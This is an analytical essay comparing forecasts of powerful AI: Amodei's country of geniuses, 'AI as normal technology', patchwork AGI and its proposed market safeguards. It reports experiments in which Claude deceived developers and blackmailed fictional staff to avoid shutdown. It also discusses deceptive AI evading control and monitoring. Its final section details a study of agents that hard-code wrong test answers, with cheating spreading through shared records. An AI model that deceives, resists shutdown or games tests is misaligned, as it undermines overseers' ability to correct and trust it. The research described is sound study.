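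He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. Much of that gain, as he acknowledges, came from fewer children dying of infections, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone can slow aging.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts a similar direction but is much more cautious about the pace. It predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital parts, creating strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks. Amodei's compressed century depends on how quickly people, or their AI systems, respond to those incentives.

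### Poorer countries and politics

Amodei is less confident about economic development than about biology, because an economy is very complex and full of constraints from humans. A new cure still has to reach village clinics, and people may refuse treatments they distrust. Corruption keeps countries poor, and poverty leads to more corruption. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy and does not think governments should let one try.

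Dario Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Smallpox vaccination is an encouraging precedent, since a determined campaign eradicated the disease without first reforming local governments.

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where annual output is about $2,000 per person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's level is around $13,000, so reaching it would take the full ten years, and rather longer allowing for population growth. By 2026, Amodei was citing his earlier essay to suggest that growth of 10 to 20% a year "may be possible",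 without mentioning that the figure had been a dream scenario for poor countries.

Amodei expects even less from AI in politics. Unlike a disease, a government's opponents can use AI too, so in terms of his framework, the return to intelligence in a conflict depends on how much the other side has. AI could help democracies and dictatorships alike, and it seems especially good for propaganda and surveillance. Amodei sees no strong reason to think it will favor peace or democracy, and says that people who want that outcome will have to fight for it.

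### The country as a threat

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the same country is a source of danger, and Amodei sorts his imagined national security adviser's worries into five classes of risk:

1. Autonomy: the country may have hostile aims of its own and the means to dominate the world.
2. Misuse for destruction: it may follow orders, including orders from terrorists.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company may control it and use it to rule everyone else.
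4. Economic disruption: it may trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
5. Indirect effects: so much new technology may arrive so quickly that societies cannot cope.

The country is a hostile state in the first case, a supply of mercenaries in the second, somebody's army in the third and a trading partner in the fourth. The metaphor works well for getting an official's attention, but anyone who wants to reduce the risks has to decide which country they mean. Security against a foreign power, for example, would do little to stop a customer who uses one copy of the model to help make a plague.

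That second risk is the clearest case in which a single copy is enough to matter, without 50 million of them or any plan among them. Amodei argues that people who could make a biological weapon are usually highly educated, with careers and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. An obedient expert for hire would give that skill to people who already have the motive.

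On the first risk, Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Lacking a body might not stop it, because it could take control of self-driving cars, build robots, or pay people. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, but points to experiments in which Claude deceived its developers or blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. Critics call such tests artificial, but he replies that ordinary training may accidentally create similar situations. In one case, Claude behaved destructively after learning to cheat in Anthropic's real training environments.

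The fourth of the five limits in Amodei's 2024 essay, constraints from humans, holds only if the geniuses accept it. He wrote that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, and set aside the case of an AI without such values. A hostile country of geniuses would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to run, but not for human permission, so it could do harm faster than an obedient one could cure disease.

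The thought experiment also has the country appear overnight, whereas elsewhere in the essay Amodei describes a smooth increase in ability over many years. A real national security adviser would have watched the AI systems improve during that time, and would probably have already been using some of them to write memos.

### A foreign nation in the labor market

Nine months before that essay, Drago and Laine (2025) wrote in *The Intelligence Curse* that if the AI companies succeeded, it would be as if a foreign nation had popped into existence, more populous than any other and full of workers who were cheaper, smarter and faster than any human. In a footnote, they suggested imagining a billion such immigrants instead. Amodei imagined a smaller population of 50 million, about that of South Korea.

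Drago and Laine worry mainly about incentives. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy people pay more tax. Countries that get most of their income from oil have less reason to do this, and many neglect their citizens, a pattern economists call the resource curse. If most income came from AI, governments and companies everywhere could be in the same position.

Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that this is a danger, not a certainty. They cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, did better still. Drago and Laine accept this but point out that few countries are like Norway.

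They also explain why copies would change what money can buy. A rich investor today struggles to buy brilliant work, because talent is rare and hard to recognize, and talented people often want to choose what they work on. The owner of a brilliant AI can copy it, and the copies will do dull work without complaint. So the copies lack the independence that gives human experts some bargaining power.

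Comparing the copies to immigrants probably makes them sound less disruptive than they would be. Immigrants compete for jobs, but they also rent flats, eat in restaurants and bring up children, which creates work for other people. An AI copy needs chips and electricity, and the money it earns goes to its owner. How much of that money would reach anyone else depends on the owners and governments.

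### What "country" and "genius" assume

In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Brake argues that AI executives' metaphors imply conclusions that nobody has defended. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the energy it takes to train a model with the energy it takes to raise a child. The comparison may be accurate about energy use, but it also suggests that the two are equally worth the energy. Brake then discusses Amodei's country of geniuses, which also implies several undefended conclusions.

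A country has something like a common purpose, or at least a government that claims to speak for it. Amodei specifies only that the copies *can* work together. If a company rents them out, two of them may work for opposite sides in the same lawsuit. Fifty million copies that each serve a different customer are a workforce, and it takes a further argument to show that they would ever act as one.

Countries also have citizens who disagree, change their minds and sometimes refuse to fight. The copies could be far more alike than any nation's people, so a fault or virtue in one may be present in all of them. Amodei warns that AI systems across the industry could also fail in similar ways because they share training methods. It is also unclear from the word "country" whether the geniuses would be loyal to their owner, their customer, their government or one another.

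Unlike a real country, the country of geniuses has no territory of its own. It occupies a building in someone else's territory, where it needs power, cooling and replacement chips, and where a government can send inspectors. A national security adviser may therefore have more options than the metaphor suggests, at least while people still control the building.

"Genius" suggests good judgement as well as ability. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C on poor evidence. A system could solve problems better than every laureate and still misjudge which problems matter or when it is wrong.

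Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made this objection about science in particular. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he predicted that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He wrote that he had been a top student all his life and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He could answer almost any exam question but found it very hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student and testing it on very hard questions with known answers, while a breakthrough like Einstein's requires asking what happens if everyone is wrong.

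Wolf expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but said this would not change his mind. According to Fortune (2025), he was still making the point that June, saying that playing the board game Go brilliantly is impressive but inventing it is the bigger challenge. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this does not refute him, because people had already posed those problems. Another of his claims, that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, does look dated in light of these solutions.

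Wolf and Amodei both think that one or two big discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei thinks people missed a connection for 25 years that a smarter reader of the literature could have made sooner. Wolf thinks scientists had to stop believing that CRISPR was just part of a bacterium's immune system. If Amodei is right, systems that know everything and combine it well should make many more discoveries like CRISPR, but if Wolf is right, they could keep filling in the gaps between things we already know.

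Wolf suggests keeping a recent discovery out of a model's training data to test whether the model starts asking the right questions. He admits this would be hard to do because developers train models on nearly everything people have written. His prediction was also conditional, since he thought developers could get something better than yes-men if they found a way to reward models for challenging what they had learned.

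In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, Siegler took up Wolf's worry and suggested that AI might need a foil. A country of copies could in principle supply one, because its owner could train some copies to attack the others' conclusions. The number of copies might also help. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of seriously questioning some textbook belief, 50 million copies would produce about 50 challenges. Somebody would still have to recognize which challenge was right, and copies with the same training might well all dismiss it.

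## Critics who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies

Wolf doubts that the geniuses would have original ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument that would hold even if the geniuses had many. They expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that however capable AI becomes in the laboratory, it will change the economy only as fast as people can build products from it, learn to use them and reorganize their work.

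Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species", so their essay offers advice as well as a forecast.

The title has confused many readers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how anyone could call such futuristic machines normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor partly agreed, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. But they do expect a slow start, and have told the AI 2027 team that 2027 will be pretty much like 2025.

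### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. The software examples below come from slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make models more capable | Large language models | Crowding around popular ideas, cost, hardware |
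| Applications | Companies build products from the models | AI code editors | Unreliability, unwritten knowledge, the danger of learning by trial and error |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Whole industries reorganize around them | Software tailored to each user | Company structure, laws, social norms |

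Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the first stage, the improvement of methods. They say it would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both benefits and harms come mainly from using AI.

AI applications take longest to develop where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That took over two decades because developers could not let cars learn through repeated crashes.

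Products can also look finished when they are not. A tool for predicting sepsis from the medical-records company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Their main example of diffusion is the electrification of factories. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a clear rise in productivity. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source but kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, and they gained little. The large gains came after they laid out factories around the production line, with power available wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. The IMF (2025) describes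 a similar delay with steam power, which required moving workers into factories, and with computers, which required firms to reorganize their administration.

This history is good evidence that an invention alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that AI will also take forty years. Nobody has to rewire a building to use a chatbot, and Amodei's geniuses could advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the factory, which an electric motor could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the worst obstacles lie outside the technology, where better advice doesn't remove them. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, although people have presumably thought of replacing it.

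### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of intelligence distracts from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Their added power comes from knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool. So they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and every improvement in AI can make both more powerful.

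A grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, because chess rewards very fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of the error in an election forecast comes from chance, so even a much smarter forecaster could do only slightly better.

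These predictions are useful because they could be proved wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor chose examples that favor their case. Searching for flaws in software looks more like chess, since a computer can quickly make and check many attempts. A machine far better than people at finding those flaws could do a lot of damage even if it remained mediocre at predicting elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They describe the danger as two steps, in which capable systems gain power and powerful systems then escape control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they worry about what goals the machine would have. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, using audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task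 requires.

### The work left for people

Once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Factory work has already changed in this way, from manual labor to monitoring machines. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who carry out safety inspections, secure loads, make repairs, talk to customers and deal with paperwork, none of which a truck does by driving itself on the highway.

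In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) applied the argument to software engineers. Engineers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, and then deliver something they can answer for. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the job. If AI made that third ten times faster and nothing else changed, the whole job would go 1.4 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5. Narayanan thinks the other two thirds are growing. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting.

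Unlike a crane, though, AI might learn to decide where to put the load. Narayanan replies that AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable answers, and that judgements about what is worth building don't have them. He and Kapoor also expect competition to keep people involved, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. They admit that competition did not reward caution in social media. It is much harder to trace harm to the company behind a news feed than to the company behind a car that crashes.

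### What they reject in each picture

Discussion of controlling a superintelligence, they write, evokes "building a galaxy brain and then keeping it in a box". They reject three assumptions behind the god in a box:

- Minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, on which a machine could leave everyone behind.
- At most important tasks, a machine acting alone could far outperform people who have machines to help them.
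- Enough ability would by itself bring control of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, and to shut it down if it behaves badly. Those who fear deceptive AI will reply that a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can study by examining a system's internals and using other AI to catch it.

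They object less to the ability attributed to the country of geniuses. Narayanan said in 2026 that even the existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, if people did the work of integrating them. But he and Kapoor deny that ability in a datacenter would *soon* produce results outside it. Amodei lists many of the same obstacles, so they differ mainly on how fast those obstacles could be overcome. Narayanan notes that testing a new treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Amodei thinks a drug with large, obvious effects could get through the process in about a year. Seeing how long the first few such drugs designed by AI take would help settle the disagreement.

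They also dislike the idea of a separate country. They want existing organizations to take in AI agents and oppose developers setting up "AI organizations" to run alongside them. A future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is "already dystopian", Narayanan said, whether or not the AI has good goals. This judgement about what people should allow makes the forecast harder to assess. If companies hand over control anyway, change could come much faster than he and Kapoor expect, even if their advice was right.

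### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, including the blogger Scott Alexander. They expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that most claims about what it cannot do will no longer matter. They dispute six claims in particular.

Those who dispute slow diffusion argue that the boldest users set the pace and the cautious ones matter little. In 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". X took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it for facts. Doctors also began using ChatGPT without waiting for a good sepsis tool, and one study found that 76% used it in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor later cited a survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot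 for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Neither figure shows how much the doctors relied on the answers.

The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use its own models as soon as they work, with few regulations in the way, so AI could speed up AI research even if every hospital and factory stayed the same. The history of electricity has little bearing on that case. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission from an argument about power.

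The reply about speed limits is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so if self-driving cars needed two decades, the software must have been learning inefficiently, and future AI may learn faster. This is only partly convincing. A teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. A company also has to show that its car is safe, which takes many miles of driving because serious accidents are rare. The AI Futures Project agrees that AI's self-improvement would be gradual, but argues that it could still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

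The AI Futures Project defends superintelligence as a meaningful idea by borrowing a joke from a paper that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human, because size is hard to define. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the best humans should be at the limit of what is possible. In 1980 the best political forecasters were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" later surpassed them, and teams of superforecasters with software then did better still.

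Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never tied human ability to biology, and that better data and tools do improve forecasts. The two sides therefore agree that performance can rise, but disagree about whether a machine alone will far outperform people who use machines, which forecasting contests can test.

The fourth dispute is over control. The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary security works against ordinary criminals but not against the Mossad. An organization with enemies like that must also make sure its own staff are loyal, and an AI much cleverer than its supervisors would require the same care about its goals. This is a sensible reply if such an AI can exist. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can, so this dispute mostly depends on the previous one.

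Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI catastrophe a "speculative" risk because further research could show that the true risk is zero. Astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, then better measurements ruled out an impact. They say nuclear war is different because more observation would not resolve the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project adds that in early March 2020, predicting a global COVID pandemic still required unproven assumptions, and people who waited for proof acted too late. Research may show that the risk from AI is zero, but that possibility is a poor reason to act as if the risk were zero now.

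Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe what comes after the world they foresee, because they think it is as unpredictable now as computers were at the start of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project guesses that their view puts the next great change 50 to 100 years away, and says that even so, people should start preparing now, as earlier generations should have done for climate change.

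It still calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to its introduction, one side still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and nanofactories, while the other expected gradual growth from year to year.

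### What the authors have said since

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. Their position is consistent, but it means that a new model, whether weak or a breakthrough, is hardly a test of their thesis, and the evidence has to come from what people do with AI.

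Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had been wrong to dismiss as an illusion the feeling that AI is arriving faster than the internet did. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while they waited for computers to become cheaper. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

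Their view of self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it achievable in the laboratory, and he opened his talk with the claim that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

He still argued that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four separate things, and that none of them automatically leads to the others. An AI might make its successor faster and cheaper, which is easy to measure, without being as creative as human researchers. He thought language models were nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, with a few possible exceptions in areas such as mathematical puzzles.

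Kapoor and Narayanan make separate arguments about AI's effect on jobs and its safety, though readers tend to conflate them. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but did not share their calm about AI's dangers. Cars changed the world, Thompson (2026) wrote, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow diffusion was their argument about jobs. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganize, so their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how well society can withstand an attack. A reader can therefore accept their economic argument and still be very worried that a single copy of a model could help someone make a plague.

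### After a slow start

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Steve Newman, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, has developed a version of this position. He thinks predictions of massive change in the next few years are unrealistic, and has argued this often enough that some readers take him for a skeptic. But in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he argues that the long-term effects could be larger than those of the industrial revolution.

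Newman's reason is that AI may cross a threshold when it becomes more adaptable than people. Viruses have a similar threshold, since one that infects 0.9 new people per patient dies out and one that infects 1.1 can sweep through a population. Until now, workers who lost a job to a machine could move to work that no machine did yet. If AI can learn the new work before they do, they lose that option, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will always move on to something else no longer holds. Newman would not be surprised if this happened within decades.

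He also imagines how AI could avoid the delays caused by people. In 2055, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres, where they need no planning permission and there are no habits to change or jobs to protect. They start mining and manufacturing, and double their number every year for ten years, reaching ten million, and then every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. They also build datacenters for ten trillion digital minds, which together do about a million times as much research as humanity.

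The arithmetic works, but the scenario assumes that ten thousand robots could make everything they need, including computer chips, very far from any supplier, which is the hardest part. People on Earth would also still have to decide whether to use the robots' inventions. Even so, Newman has found a real gap in the comparison with electricity. Human institutions slow a technology down only where it depends on them, and a sufficiently independent AI economy might not depend on them.

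In *Return from Erewhon*, a working paper from Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, climate scientist Carter Powis (2026) complains that stories in which machines kill us and stories in which they save us both imply that people should do nothing. He asks what would have to be true for AI to change everything, then checks those conditions against what we know of how the world works, including what no AI could do, however advanced.

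Powis does not deny that AI could be transformative. He also asks how people would keep contributing to the economy after AI had automated knowledge work, which is a harder case than Narayanan's crane operator, who still has a machine to run. He writes that whether the future stays centered on humans is "up to us".

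## Critics who expect many systems and no single mind

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute how quickly AI will change the world, but other critics dispute what form AI will take. They expect a web of models, software tools, companies and people, with no central machine that could be called AGI. Some of them think this web could become superintelligent, so they can share many of Amodei's expectations and still reject both pictures.

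### No single entity and no single moment

Séb Krier, who objected to the "Sand God", works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he rejects the idea of AGI as a "single omniscient brain-God", though he expects AI agents to be superintelligent both individually and together. He compares talking about AGI as one entity to talking about "Finance" as one thing. Finance can wreck an economy, but it has no clear starting date and no single set of goals.

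His main reason is that a huge general model is expensive to run, and a smaller one can do many jobs well enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a large model costs a dollar a task, a small one costs two cents, and the small one can handle 90 tasks out of 100. A business pays $100 if it sends all 100 tasks to the large model, and $11.80 if it sends only the ten hard ones there. Few businesses would ignore that saving. But $10 of the $11.80 still goes to the large model's owner, so a market with many models in use could leave most of the money with a few companies.

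Krier gave another reason in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among people doing different jobs in different places. Krier thinks the same is true of one giant model. He expects lasting demand for "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to a firm's private data, permissions and tools. He called this one of his "hot takes" and was not sure of it. He also does not expect complete decentralization, because he granted that Walmart gains enormously from its size.

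In *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"*, Krier complains that people think too much about laboratories and too little about customers. Customers shape AI systems through what they will pay for, and he thinks people who forget this imagine AGIs that do things for their own sake. But demand is a weaker safeguard than he suggests, because some customers want harmful things and others won't notice when an agent does something they never asked for.

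The number of systems also affects how suddenly they arrive. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* observes that a sudden jump in ability would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and for a single deployment to matter more than all the others. Both become less likely if ability arrives through thousands of products. In a September 2025 post quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), Krier nonetheless called the idea of AIs as a separate species with goals of their own "not impossible", and said he used to have more sympathy for it.

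### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

Krier credits part of his view to Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) argues that people built all three to handle more information than one mind can. They do this by reducing a complicated world to narrow inputs, such as prices, entries on a form or bits, and then finding patterns in them without understanding the context. This makes all three "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid". The security clearance process, for example, is an opaque system that makes important decisions.

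Danzig therefore thinks AI will need to be supervised the way organizations supervise junior bureaucrats, with training and probation, then regular audits, followed by promotion or removal. Engineers, by contrast, usually test a machine thoroughly and then put it into service. Societies took centuries to develop such supervision for bureaucracies and markets, and he warns that they will have much less time to do it for AI. He also expects the most urgent problems to come from what existing markets and bureaucracies do with AI. When he wrote, machines were already initiating about three quarters of American stock trades.

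His comparison with markets has held up less well than his comparison with bureaucrats. A market has no plan, whereas people now give AI agents a goal and let them work on it for hours. An official, like an AI agent, might pursue his own aims, and methods for supervising officials were at least designed to deal with that risk.

Danzig thanks the political scientist Henry Farrell for sharing his thinking on markets and bureaucracies. Three years later, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) took the comparison further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that a large model is a way for people to use what other people have written, as libraries and print are, and not an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers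 during training. They also compare a model to a price, because both are useful despite losing most of the detail. A price compresses everything about how a product reached the shop into one number.

Print played a part in the French Revolution, and Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI to print makes AI's potential impact look larger, not smaller. One of their worries is that models could make culture more uniform, because they work best on what was common in their training data and worst on what was rare. They suggest building groups of models that have different perspectives and argue with one another. This would also help with the worry that fifty million copies of one genius would all make the same mistake.

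The claim that large models aren't agents was easier to defend in March 2025. Models can now prove an open conjecture or spend a day fixing software, which a library catalog cannot do. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi still made most of the same argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they wrote that AI is "not the apotheosis of the robot gods". Their best points hold even if a model is an agent. Its knowledge still came from millions of people, and the companies that own it still have an incentive to pay those people as little as possible.

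### Patchwork AGI

Krier also wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* with four other Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. Under its *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, a group of agents could reach that standard together before any single agent did.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

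The example has dated quickly, because one agent can now search, read documents and run code. The researchers also pointed out that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours, but the best can now often do a day's work. The general idea still holds, because some tasks will be too big or too varied for one agent as long as agents have limits. But if each agent soon becomes general by itself, there will be many AGIs and the patchwork stage may be very short.

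For a patchwork to form, agents have to find each other and exchange requests. Developers have already published standard formats for this, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Tomašev and colleagues say the patchwork could form gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better *orchestrator*, the software that divides up a task and assigns the parts. A sudden change would be the single moment that Krier doubts, though it might go unnoticed. Because there would be no single system to test, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

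The patchwork might also include humans. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs, the researchers would still count the whole as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They describe patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly coordinate and check the work.

Agents with different owners are already interacting. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of the big posts speculated that agents should treat Claude as a god. Moltbook shows that agents can meet in large numbers without anyone first designing a safe market for them, but not that they can do more together than separately.

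### Safeguards for a patchwork

Most methods for making AI safe deal with one model at a time, so Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for groups:

- *Market design* sets the rules under which agents deal with each other. Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner and puts down a deposit that it loses if it behaves badly. Circuit breakers halt trading when activity spikes.
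- *Baseline agent safety* sets conditions for entry. An agent must resist manipulation by other agents and stop when an authorized person tells it to.
- *Monitoring and oversight* covers real-time tracking, attempts to break the system before criminals do, and human overseers with the power to intervene.
- *Regulation* adds legal liability, compulsory insurance and limits on how much computing power one group can acquire.

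The market would run in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet and real financial systems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes impermeable sandboxes from permeable ones, which let some activity through. An unplanned, fully permeable sandbox amounts to AI agents taking part in the human economy, which is where things are heading by default.

Under one specific proposal, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Leakage, as the researchers call it, is the harder problem. An agent market is valuable only if it affects the real world, but harm can escape through every channel that lets it do so. Boxed oracles have the same problem. Asking a person to approve each important action helps only while there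 are few enough actions for that person to read.

The researchers argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch dealings between agents more easily than they can inspect a machine's thoughts. This is plausible as long as the agents have to use channels that overseers can read. But somebody has to run the registry, hold the deposits and operate the circuit breakers, and the researchers admit that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture these controls. Their plan for a world without a center therefore still depends on central controls, most of which don't yet exist.

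### One, many, and many of the same

Krier expects a great many AI systems, whereas the god in a box is a single system. Amodei also imagines millions of agents in the country of geniuses, but they are copies of one model in one datacenter, with one owner who could give them all the same order. The agents in Krier's web differ in design, belong to rival companies and governments, and run in many places, so anyone who wanted the whole web to do something would have to pay, persuade or legislate.

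The line between Krier's many agents and Amodei's country of copies is blurry in practice. Krier expects many specialized agents to descend from a few common models. His DeepMind paper adds that the agents may all be copies of one model, and treats this as an advantage because copies should have fewer conflicts with each other. If a company rented out Amodei's copies, they too would take orders from millions of customers. The number of machines matters less here than the number of people or organizations that can independently decide what the machines do.

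### How cheating spreads among agents

Recent experiments give some evidence about how agents influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, fixing their designs and predictions in advance, and ran them with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Nearly half of that total comes from 2,292 agents that were counted four times, once per round.

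Each agent received a programming problem, with instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. One of the tests had a wrong answer written into it, so correct code was bound to fail. An agent was honest if it failed the test or reported the fault, and cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer.

Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated when it held a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

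Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably play a part. The agents may take acceptance as permission. Lone agents had no example to copy, but 30 of 68 cheated after being told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Agents may also learn how to cheat from the examples they see, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, none of it marked as accepted, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%. Nobody cheated on the other problem, so the spread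 depended heavily on the task. Size alone did little harm, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

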